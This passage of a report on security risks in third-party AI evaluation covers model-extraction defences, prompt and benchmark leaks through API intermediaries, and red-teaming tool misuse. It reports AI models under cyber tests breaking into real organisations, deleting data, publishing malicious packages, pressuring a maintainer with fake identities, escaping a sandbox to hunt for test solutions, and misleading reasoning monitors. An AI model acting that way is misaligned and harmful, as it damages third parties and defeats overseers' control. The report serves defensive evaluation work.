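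If the provider has also set its monitoring system to ignore the account, the requests may go unreviewed. It would be safer to raise the limit only for the models and dates of a planned test, and to keep recording the traffic so that a reviewer can compare it with the test schedule.

There is no known public report of a confirmed extraction through an evaluator's account. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's statement that distillers often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for security research, education and start-ups. That suggests some of them pretended to be researchers, but it doesn't show that they took over a real evaluator's account. Hurel and colleagues include "capability reconstruction" among seven categories of risk from outside evaluation, and warn of a gap between publicly identified risks and possible ones.

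The theft from METR shows how many requests a thief could make with an evaluator's key. At two cents each, $600,000 would pay for 30 million requests, nearly twice the total in Anthropic's February accusation. The purpose of the thief's requests is still unknown.

### Restricting scores and reasoning

Finlayson and colleagues say that removing logit bias from an API would stop the known ways of recovering a complete set of scores. Carlini and colleagues suggest milder changes. A provider could let customers ban particular tokens but not adjust their scores, or could refuse requests that use logit bias and log-probabilities together, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. It could also add meaningless extra dimensions to the final layer, so that a model with a hidden width of 768 appears to have a width of 1,024. This would barely change the model's predictions, so it would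 have almost no effect on evaluators.

Adding random noise to the scores would harm tests more. To estimate the chance of a forbidden three-token answer, an evaluator adds the log-probabilities of its three tokens. If each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about 0.87. A true probability of one in 8,000 could then easily be estimated as anything from one in 3,400 to one in 19,000. If log-probabilities were removed, the evaluator would have to go back to sampling thousands of answers.

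Evaluators would also lose a way to check which model they are testing. If a model's outputs change but still lie in the same set of directions, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or part of the model. If the directions change too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. Finlayson and colleagues used the ellipse, a finer test, to tell an open model from a version saved slightly earlier in training. Such checks would help researchers who buy access through resellers, which may supply a different model from the one advertised. As of late 2025, though, OpenAI was the only major provider that still offered log-probabilities, and only for a few models.

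Restricting public access to scores is reasonable, but it protects a small part of the model and does little to prevent distillation. A developer therefore loses little protection by restoring access for a trusted evaluator, who can use the scores to measure rare behaviour.

Hiding a model's reasoning addresses distillation more directly, because worked solutions are very good training material. People still try to get them. The requests that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek were for a reconstruction of the reasoning, and Moonshot AI allegedly tried to get the same in a later phase of its campaign. A reconstruction may differ from the reasoning the model used, but a student model can still learn from it if it leads to the right answer. Anthropic now runs classifiers to detect such requests. These could also flag evaluators who ask a model to explain its answers so they can test whether the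 explanations are honest.

### Marking or altering the answers

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. In one common design, a secret rule divides the vocabulary in half before each token, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text would use the favoured half about 50% of the time, while watermarked text might use it 60% of the time. Over 100 tokens, that difference is only two standard deviations, which could be chance, but over 1,000 tokens it is more than six, which is very strong evidence of a watermark.

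A watermark doesn't prevent distillation, but at best it helps a developer show afterwards that a competitor trained on its model's answers. This only works if the pattern survives the student's training, and a distiller could weaken it by having another model rephrase the answers first. Short answers and computer code are harder to watermark because there are fewer acceptable ways to write them. The ellipse can't show that a student was trained on the model's answers, because the student has its own ellipse.

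A watermarked model behaves slightly differently from the unmarked one, which is a drawback for evaluators. A small push towards certain tokens is unlikely to change a benchmark score by much, but it could matter when a test measures how often a model produces one exact phrase. The evaluator could ask the provider to switch the watermark off, but then the answers would carry no mark if somebody stole them and used them for training.

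Developers can also make a model's answers less useful for training a student model. Anthropic says it is working on safeguards that would do this without making the service worse for legitimate customers. Distilling companies watch for such measures, and NSA, CISA and FBI report that these companies have systems for checking the quality of the answers they receive.

This kind of defence could mislead an evaluator if the provider mistakes a test for distillation. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of hacking problems, but the provider quietly weakens its answers to a fifth of the requests, reducing the success rate on those to 40%. The evaluator would record 64% and understate how dangerous the model is, and the transcripts would not show why. Providers that use such defences should turn them off for agreed safety tests, or at least tell the evaluator which answers they altered.

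### Monitoring queries

Monitoring has had some success. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But when distillers are rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent accounts. Suppose 100 accounts in a million belong to distillers, and the detector catches 95 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. More than 90% of the roughly 1,095 flagged accounts would be innocent. Evaluators would probably be over-represented among them because their traffic looks similar to distillers' traffic, and an automatic ban could end a test shortly before a model's release.

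Carlini and colleagues note that researchers have defeated many proposed extraction detectors, and that an attacker can get around a per-account limit by opening many accounts. To link those accounts, a provider has to store and compare all its customers' queries, which creates a privacy risk.

Keeping a record of requests is a particular problem for evaluators with confidential questions, who may have asked for zero data retention to keep their tests secret. A provider that deletes every request can't look back over three months of traffic for a pattern, but it can still keep request counts, times and internet addresses. It could probably use these to detect an unplanned jump in volume, but not to detect someone copying the model within the evaluator's usual schedule.

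## Leaks of test questions, transcripts and findings

Evaluators ask for zero data retention because testing a model means sending their questions to the company that runs it. Developers have a similar worry about evaluators, who store answers from unreleased models and notes on unfixed weaknesses. Both also have to trust any gateway, reseller or hosting company that handles the requests.

Encryption doesn't remove this problem, because it usually protects a request only while it travels from one machine to the next. A gateway decrypts the request to forward it, and the company running the model decrypts it again to produce an answer.

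### What each leak damages

A benchmark no longer measures skill accurately if the model has already seen some of the questions. Suppose a model would solve half of a set of 500 problems if it had seen none of them, but its training data included 100 of them with answers, so it gets those 100 right. Its score would be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%, and the transcripts might not show where the extra ten points came from. In a test of hacking ability, this would make the model look more dangerous than it is. In a test of refusals, a model that had learned to refuse those exact prompts would look safer than it is. The second error is worse because the developer might release the model.

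The company serving the judge model can damage a benchmark more than the company serving the model under test, because it also receives the correct answers.

Leaked transcripts can reveal what an unreleased model can do. Even minor details about a developer's systems can be useful to outsiders. For example, a naming format from the breach at Mercor reportedly helped a group find Claude Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces that breach to the compromise of LiteLLM and reports that the attackers allegedly took about four terabytes of data.

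Transcripts may also contain secrets that the evaluator can't see. Some APIs return a model's hidden reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer's software sends back with the next request. According to OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, researchers used weaker models to recover the contents of such blocks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They recovered reasoning, API keys and passwords from public logs. An evaluator who published complete transcripts could have exposed a developer's hidden reasoning while believing nobody could read it. Deleting the blocks before publication would prevent this.

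A finding about a safeguard is most dangerous if it leaks before the developer fixes the fault. If an evaluator reports a working jailbreak and the fix takes three weeks, a leak on the first day gives attackers three weeks to use it. After the fix, the finding loses most of its use to attackers, though the same method may work on other models. A leaked test question can't be fixed, so the evaluator has to write a new one.

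### METR's exposed transcripts

In early May 2026, around the time hackers were targeting METR, the organisation accidentally exposed some of its unpublished data. Its public transcript viewer included a function that accepted queries in SQL, the standard language for retrieving records from a database. The function was read-only, so visitors could copy the records they could read but not change them.

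The function returned only public data by default. METR says a bug also made unpublished evaluation data accessible, but does not describe the bug. In one common bug of this kind, a server limits queries about test runs to public runs but does not apply the same limit to queries about the messages within runs.

The database was supposed to contain only class 2 data, from public models. METR had mistakenly loaded some class 3 data, which could include outputs from private models or hidden chain of thought. METR does not say which models the data came from or how much there was.

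An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it to METR, which took the function offline and paid a bounty. The hackers had also probed the function while scanning METR's other services, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any private data. METR considers it highly unlikely that they did, because they would have had to work out how to exploit the bug, find the sensitive transcripts and download them without causing a single error message.

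This reasoning is fairly convincing for attackers who use AI agents to search for flaws by trial and error, since most of their attempts fail and leave errors behind. It would be weaker for someone who already knew how the database was organised. METR also says that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody accessed class 3 or class 4 data in either of its incidents, but its detailed reasons concern only this group. METR showed its account to several of the AI companies it works with before publication, and made minor wording changes after their feedback.

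After the tip-off, METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off internal access to sensitive data. A few days later, it put the vulnerable function back online without noticing the bug, though the attackers did not try it again. METR now runs public applications in an environment separate from its internal systems, so a similar mistake should not expose private data. It also logs more database queries, which should make it easier to tell what an intruder has read.

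Old transcripts can help an attacker break into other systems. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that the coding-tool company Cursor shared records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, with the model-hosting company Fireworks AI. Fireworks exposed the access key, and an attacker copied the records. Some contained working credentials, which the attacker used to enter Cursor's other tools. On 29 October 2026, the attacker used a stolen internal credential to place a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours.

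An agent evaluation produces similar records because the harness saves the output of every command. If a command prints an environment variable containing a key, the key goes into the transcript. Evaluators can reduce this risk by removing credentials from transcripts before storing them and by deleting transcripts they no longer need.

### Two million planted secrets

HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, led an experiment to find out where prompts go after customers send them. Between July and November 2026, his team sent nearly two million requests to AI services. The prompts contained fake secrets, such as unique web links, links to private code repositories and keys for AWS accounts that the team controlled. The team then waited to see whether anyone used the secrets.

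According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, a summary of Ars Technica's report, Moore put each secret in only one request to one provider. Nobody is likely to guess a link that contains a long random string, so anyone who visited it must have obtained it from that request or a copy. The researchers could then look up when and by which route they had sent it.

A request can pass through a reseller and a router, which chooses among hosting companies, on its way to the host. To find out which of them had leaked a prompt, Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers. Suppose 10% of the secrets sent through one reseller are later used, but none of the 100 sent to the same host through another are. If the host were leaking 10% of all requests, the chance of no leaks among those 100 would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000, so the first reseller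 would be a much more likely source than the host.

The experiment found signs of a break-in at at least three hosting companies. In the most serious case, attackers took a couple of hundred AWS keys, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. They tested some of the keys within hours and used them to make tens of thousands of requests. They looked for stored files and passwords, tried to switch on AI models and added user accounts so they could return. One host had rejected some of the stolen prompts before they reached a model, which led Moore to conclude that the attackers were copying requests as the host's systems received them. The same systems handled real customers' prompts, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

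Several resellers that operated through an AI marketplace could read and keep prompts using its ordinary logging features. Moore concluded that some had passed data to people who later used the planted credentials.

The experiment also found that a Chinese AI laboratory's systems had opened links from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October, and from about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. The higher figure may reflect a different mix of routes, but the settings gave little protection. Some American hosting companies resold the laboratory's models, and its systems also opened links from requests sent through them. Root.cz, a Czech technology site that also summarised the Ars Technica article, names MiniMax as a company that received data through intermediaries.

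A program could have opened many of these links, so the visits don't prove that a person read each prompt. But Dragos found that one link had appeared in a company's internal chat in China. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link that someone in China opened 24 days after the researchers sent it. Visits from several other devices followed, so someone had evidently kept the text or passed it on.

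### How the companies replied

OpenRouter, a large router that carried many of the test prompts, said its own systems had not been breached. It removed three hosting companies, notified customers who might have been affected and withdrew the zero-data-retention label from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* includes explanations from four hosting companies.

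| Company | Its explanation | Requests involved |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, which let an outsider download stored prompts | Samples from June and July for MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server and took application credentials | DeepSeek V4 Flash requests from OpenRouter on 21–22 October, and possibly until 8 November |
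| Novita | A configuration mistake sent requests to MiniMax's own API | Some MiniMax requests from 28 May to 11 November |
| Atlas Cloud | It withdrew its models voluntarily for security tests after an incident involving another company | Not stated |

ENTER.CO identifies the first three as the companies OpenRouter removed. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the removed companies, and treats the three disclosures as separate. The companies' own admissions matter more to their customers than this disagreement. Novita's explanation supports Moore's finding that some hosts passed requests to a Chinese developer. ENTER.CO includes no reply from MiniMax.

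### What planted secrets can't detect

Moore's method detects a leak only if someone uses the secret. Suppose an evaluator sends 10,000 planted keys through a provider and nobody tries any of them. The evaluator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 prompts are both leaked and exploited. But if only one thief in a hundred tries a key, as many as 3% of prompts could be leaking. A competitor collecting benchmark questions might never try the keys.

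The experiment also doesn't show that every provider leaks prompts. Every exposure in the table with a named model involves a Chinese developer's model hosted by another company. An evaluator who contracts directly with OpenAI or Anthropic has to trust fewer companies, and Moore recommends going directly to a major provider when running the model on one's own machines isn't possible. Evaluators who need a router can choose the hosting company themselves instead of letting the router choose.

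### What zero data retention covers

The protection a customer gets from zero data retention depends on how the company offering it applies the promise. Tangle's *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* describes a setting that customers can turn on to make its gateway use only providers that have agreed to delete request data immediately. The setting excludes independent operators because they report which provider they use, and Tangle can't verify those reports.

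The promise may not apply to every company that handles a request. Moore writes that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". According to ConductAtlas' *Disclaimer of Responsibility for Third-Party AI Provider Data Handling*, OpenRouter's privacy policy disclaims responsibility for what model providers do with customers' prompts, including using them for training. Evaluators therefore need to check the model provider's terms as well as the router's.

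A provider that keeps its promise of zero data retention still holds each request briefly while the model processes it. In November 2026, an attacker broke into a server at NEAR AI and could have watched requests as they arrived, including those sent in "confidential mode", according to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026). Zero data retention would not have stopped this, and it doesn't cover copies in the evaluator's own logs or those held by a different company that serves the judge model.

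Deleting prompts still limits how much an intruder can take. If an evaluator sends 1,000 questions a day and the provider keeps them for 30 days, an intruder could copy 30,000 at once. With zero retention, an intruder who spent two days inside the provider's systems would see about 2,000. The outsider who downloaded prompts from Together AI could get them only because the company had stored them.

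Customers have no direct way to see whether a provider has deleted their data. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (July 2026) reported that xAI's Grok coding agent had been uploading users' entire codebases, even after they tried to opt out. A researcher could discover the uploads because they started on the user's machine. xAI promised to delete the code, but it wasn't clear whether the company would tell users when it had.

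Planted links offer a partial check. If someone opens a link days after the request, either the provider broke its promise or somebody else obtained a copy. The test should catch providers that forward requests carelessly, but it will miss those that store prompts without opening the links, so an unopened link is much weaker evidence. OpenRouter says it will use Dragos's method permanently and will require checks before restoring the zero-retention label to any of the 125 endpoints.

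### Protecting a benchmark

The evidence that private benchmark questions leak through APIs is mostly indirect. Moore's experiment shows that outsiders can obtain prompts, and other research shows that confidential material can end up in training data. Ayrey searched all public datasets on Hugging Face and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 of them (*Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*). A leaked test question could also end up in a public dataset, but it would be much harder to notice because, unlike a credential, it doesn't unlock an account that its owner can monitor.

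Evaluators can look for leaks by holding back some of their questions. Suppose they use 400 questions regularly for a year and keep another 100 of similar difficulty offline. If a new model then scores 80% on the first group and 70% on the second, the difference is ten points with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.05

or five points. A gap of two standard errors is a good reason to suspect a leak, but it could also mean that the held-back questions were slightly harder.

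A canary string can help keep a benchmark out of training data. The benchmark's author puts the same long random string in every file so that developers can find those files in their training data and remove them. This works only if developers look for the string and nobody has deleted it. If a model can complete the string after seeing the first half, its training data probably included the benchmark or another document that quoted the string.

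Markers are less useful for questions sent through an API, because the harness normally sends only the question, not the rest of the file. Adding the marker to the prompt would reveal to the provider, and perhaps to the model, that the request is a test. An evaluator could instead mix in a few invented questions, using different ones for each provider. If another company's model later produced details of a question sent to only one provider, the evaluator could start by investigating that provider. Evaluators need to be more careful with planted web links in agent tests, since the model under test might open them.

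Held-back questions stop being secret once the evaluator sends them to a provider. An evaluator with 100 held-back questions could use 20 for each new model, which would make them last for five tests. But a score of 70% on 20 questions has a standard error of about ten percentage points, which is too large to detect most leaks.

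## Tests that attack systems outside their scope

Red-teaming tools and cyber tests can harm organisations that never agreed to take part. Someone may deliberately aim a tool at them, or a model under test may reach their computers by accident. There is little sign so far that criminals use AI red-teaming tools, but models under test broke into real organisations' systems in several evaluations between January and July 2026.

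### How a testing tool can serve an attacker

A red-teaming tool repeatedly generates an adversarial prompt, sends it to a target and scores the reply, often using the score to choose the next prompt. A tester uses the results to decide what needs fixing, but an attacker could run the same process and keep the prompts that succeed. Automatic scoring saves both a lot of work. If one prompt in 500 succeeds, a person who takes 30 seconds to read each reply needs about four hours to find it.

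The same software can run a legitimate test or an attack, because the target's address is only a setting. A test is legitimate if the target's owner has agreed to it, which the software cannot verify.

Hosted testing services add another risk because their own machines send the prompts to whatever chatbot or API address the user enters. If the service doesn't check who controls that address, a user could aim the tests at a competitor's customer-support bot. The bot's owner would see traffic from the testing company, not from the user who ordered the test, and would pay for the answers even if every attack failed.

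### What criminals are known to have used

No well-documented criminal case appears to involve a tool built for red-teaming AI models, such as garak or PyRIT. The closest may be the case of Storm-2139, a group Microsoft accused of using stolen keys to generate images the company's filters should have blocked. Those allegations concern stolen access and don't depend on whether the group used a testing tool.

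Criminals have misused tools for testing ordinary computer networks. Ransomware gangs have used Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for simulating intrusions, for years, and Microsoft went to court in 2023 to disrupt unlicensed copies. The newer HexStrike AI lets a language model operate conventional hacking tools. Check Point reported in September 2025 that people on criminal forums were discussing its use against new flaws in Citrix products. Forum posts are weak evidence of real attacks, and the targets discussed were network devices, not AI models.

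The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because the victim of a jailbreak campaign sees the prompts but usually can't tell which program wrote them.

### Open or restricted release

Anthropic has argued for open testing tools and published one called Petri. Petri uses an "auditor" model to simulate scenarios for the model being tested and a "judge" model to score the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and describes it as part of an effort to make alignment tools "open and useful for the whole AI development community". The UK AI Security Institute uses it as a major part of its tests for sabotage. Outsiders can repeat a published result only if they can run the same software, and small companies can use open tests that they couldn't afford to build.

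The case for restriction is that a method for finding weaknesses helps attackers until somebody fixes those weaknesses. Anthropic took this view when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave selected defenders a head start. OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and encouraged defenders to apply after the Hugging Face incident (OpenAI, 2026). But both companies were restricting powerful models, and their argument applies less well to testing software.

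A general test harness gives attackers little that a competent programmer couldn't write, and it helps many defenders. Publishing a collection of new, working jailbreaks is riskier because attackers can use them immediately, so it makes sense to release the harness and scoring code but hold back working attacks until developers have had time to respond. This makes results harder to reproduce for a few weeks or months.

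### Honest researchers and safe harbours

Most developers' terms forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which is what red-teamers do. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, has pointed out that people are therefore not allowed to test whether a jailbroken ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini could threaten US national security. A researcher who tries anyway could lose an account mid-study or face a legal threat. Criminals with stolen keys and disposable accounts have much less to lose, so the bans probably deter honest researchers more than criminals.

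Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* says that companies often block safety research through their terms or suspend researchers who report flaws. It summarises a 2024 paper that found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The paper proposed a safe harbour, a promise not to punish or sue people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules.

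According to CyberScoop, the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. But much AI research doesn't involve breaking into anything. A researcher may only ask a model questions and record answers it shouldn't give, and it is less clear how anti-hacking rules apply to that work.

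In January, HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report flaws, published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor to cover this work (HackerOne, 2026). Organisations that adopt it use its standard terms to authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems. If an organisation and a researcher disagree about whether research was in good faith, HackerOne tells them to look to common best practice in security research, but this may not help much when the method is new.

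The protection also covers only systems that the adopting organisation has the authority to let others test. A shop that adopts the safe harbour can permit attacks on its chatbot, but it can't waive the terms of the company that supplies the underlying model. A researcher would need to check both the shop's safe harbour and the supplier's terms.

The leading developers mostly give permission through schemes that people have to join, such as Trusted Access for Cyber. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also offered up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that consistently defeated their safeguards against biological weapons, but only to researchers they had invited or accepted. These schemes give honest researchers clear permission and let the company screen out criminals. They also let the company choose its critics, so they don't replace a general safe harbour.

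No safe harbour would cover a test that reaches a stranger's computers, because the stranger has promised nothing.

### Irregular's misconfigured tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal tests had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cyber tests for anything similar. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had searched 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. In four of these, Claude had attacked the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents. All three involved test environments from Irregular.

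In each test, Claude had to find a flag hidden on another machine in a fictional network. The prompts described this as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look. Anthropic says the filters it had switched off for testing would have blocked the attacks.

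| Test | Internet access | Reported effect outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Open by mistake | Took credentials, reached several hundred rows of a real company's data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Open by mistake | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's systems |
| Anthropic research model, one run | Open by mistake | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |
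| Early Claude Opus 4.6, one run | Open by mistake | Broke into outside systems |
| OpenAI, Google and Meta models at Irregular | Open by mistake | Breached outside systems, including a real website in OpenAI's case |
| UK AI Security Institute, 10 runs | Allowed on purpose | Took 19 unauthorised actions, with no harm found |
| OpenAI's internal tests | Limited to a package server | Ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data |

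Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day the review began, and notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. The office of US Representative Casar published a letter complaining that the earliest incident, in April, had gone undetected for about three months and that Anthropic had started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

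In August, while collecting transcripts for an independent review by METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set contained the fourth incident, which dated from January, so the delay was longer than it had first appeared. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

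In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, largely because Claude kept describing the real systems as simulated in its written reasoning. After further experiments, Anthropic changed its explanation, concluding that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. It still thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet.

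### How many faults were there?

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented a company name that matched a real but little-known web domain, and their background check missed the match. The instructions gave the correct internal addresses, and most runs stayed inside the simulation. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real domain, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

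Irregular maintains that its customers' disclosures all refer to one issue in a single scenario. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario, and only one of them began with a matching company name. All three involved an open internet connection. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that staff had not configured the isolation controls for the tests. This setup error explains all the incidents better than the matching name does.

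Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar criticism in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," he said. He also noted that Irregular gave no dates, named nobody responsible for its fixes and offered no way for outsiders to check that the fixes had worked. The Record adds that the company did not say how many incidents there were in total.

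*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about the incidents in late July and that Google was the last to disclose them publicly. Irregular said in August that it had timed its own account to follow statements from all relevant customers, but only three of the four had made statements by then.

### A test with internet access on purpose

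The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave its models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Its August report on the incident covers 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. Models went beyond the simulated network in 10 of those runs. The institute attributed 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Claude Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

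In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases the model had come close to succeeding and had failed only because people were cautious.

The task prompt listed the networks that the models were allowed to attack and several systems that they weren't, but it didn't specify how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a configuration mistake made it look as though the models could complete the exercise only by going out of bounds. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the runs began, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour.

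Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, far above Irregular's figure of less than 0.01%. The tasks, models and counting methods differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of allowing internet access. Still, given this gap, evaluators can't assume Irregular's low rate is typical.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's internal tests had no direct internet connection, and the models could install software only through a package server that OpenAI ran. Some tests used ExploitGym, a difficult set of hacking exercises, with OpenAI's usual safeguards reduced. In July, the models got around the isolation by exploiting previously unknown flaws, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the exercises' solutions.

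According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test material into a public dataset. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. It also reported that the models had used four accounts on four other services.

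Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff linked it to the intrusion the next day. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen signs of unauthorised internet access, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand the significance of those signs.

The choice of tasks also contributed. The 898 ExploitGym exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that the models discussed in unauthorised messages to one another.

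OpenAI has since built more isolated sandboxes and added network controls, so that one compromised service should not provide a route to the internet. It also requires automated monitoring of the models' reasoning in all tool-using tests that involve a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident, so the monitor may do less well on a new kind of failure.

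### Checking the target

A hosted testing service can check ownership of the system being tested the way companies that issue website security certificates do. It gives the user a random string to publish in the domain's settings or in a file on the site, which only someone in control of the site can do. For an API without a website, it can require the endpoint to return the string. The service should repeat the check before each large test, because domains and cloud addresses change hands. This would stop someone from testing a competitor's bot, but it wouldn't show that the company supplying the model had agreed to the test.

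Evaluators who build simulated networks need domain names that nobody else can own. Internet standards reserve names ending in ".test" for this purpose, so a fictional company at "northfield.test" could not share its address with a real one. But the model can infer from the ending that it is in a test, which may change its behaviour.

An evaluator who wants to use a realistic domain name can register it and keep renewing it. Irregular instead plans to recheck names before each run, since someone may register a matching domain after the test is built. Woodward points out that rechecking addresses only one of Irregular's explanations, because Irregular also said its original check had missed the domain. Owning the domain protects against both problems and costs a few pounds a year.

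Neither method would have been enough at Irregular. In one run, a model moved on to a site with a similar name and found credentials there. Anthropic's research model scanned thousands of unrelated addresses. Only blocking outside connections would have protected all of these systems.

### Blocking outbound traffic

Since August, Anthropic has asked organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default. The test environment may connect only to the model's API, and the API keys must stay outside it. Evaluators must check this before every evaluation. They should also first have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

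A basic check is to try to reach several outside servers from inside the sandbox and confirm that every attempt fails. This would probably have exposed Irregular's mistake in minutes, but not the unknown flaws in OpenAI's set-up, where the direct connection was already closed. Any service that the sandbox can reach is part of its boundary and needs its own restrictions.

Testing a sandbox for weaknesses takes time, which evaluators often don't have. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release, and half a day of sandbox testing would use between a sixth and a quarter of that. Evaluators can do most of this testing beforehand with an older model, but a more capable model may find weaknesses that the older one missed.

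Blocking the internet also makes some tests less informative. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) and Irregular both warn that a test without internet access may no longer represent a realistic risk, since real attackers are usually online. Evaluators can restore some realism by putting copies of common tools and documentation inside the sandbox. The UK institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is building finer controls into its simulated networks. This approach seems better than a complete ban, as long as somebody watches the traffic during the test.

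### Instructions and stop conditions

Anthropic tells evaluators to list the permitted targets and actions in the prompt and to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." That instruction remains clear even if the network turns out to be open. If the prompt instead says "You do not have internet access," an open network makes the statement false, and the model may treat real systems as simulated.

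Clear instructions make some models less likely to attack systems outside a test's scope, but they can't replace a network block. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But in a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

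Evaluators can also reduce the pressure on models to break the rules. Anthropic asks its partners to confirm that each task has a solution, and the UK institute is adding similar checks. This is difficult for the hardest tests, which may have no known answer. The prompt can instead let the model report that it is stuck, and the harness can record this separately from a wrong answer. Some models might then give up too early and seem less capable than they are.

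Reviewing a sample of transcripts afterwards is unlikely to catch rare incidents. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 1% of its 141,006 runs, the chance of including at least one of the six runs involved in incidents would have been 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. With a 10% sample, it would have been 47%. The runs in the four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, which would have left plenty of time to stop them through live monitoring.

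OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A model that acts every ten seconds could take 180 more actions in that time. Anthropic's new monitor for its internal tests blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. This is safer, but the tests require hacking, so the monitor could mistake permitted actions for suspicious ones. If it wrongly stopped one action in 1,000, about 26% of runs with 300 actions would end early. Harder tasks usually take more actions, so more of their runs would end early and the test could understate the model's ability.

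A rule that ends the run when the model contacts any address outside an approved list should cause fewer false alarms, because it doesn't depend on judging the model's intent, and it is also harder to mislead. Anthropic found that one set of monitors, which review the model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led them to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

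### Recording each run's configuration

When an evaluator discovers a fault, it needs to know which earlier tests the fault affected. A commentary in SC Media proposes that every run should leave a dated record of its configuration. An entry might look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Example | What it shows later |
|---|---|---|
| Run and time | Run 4127, 14 July, 09:20 to 19:45 | Whether the run took place while the fault existed |
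| Environment version | Build 3.2 | Whether it used the faulty build |
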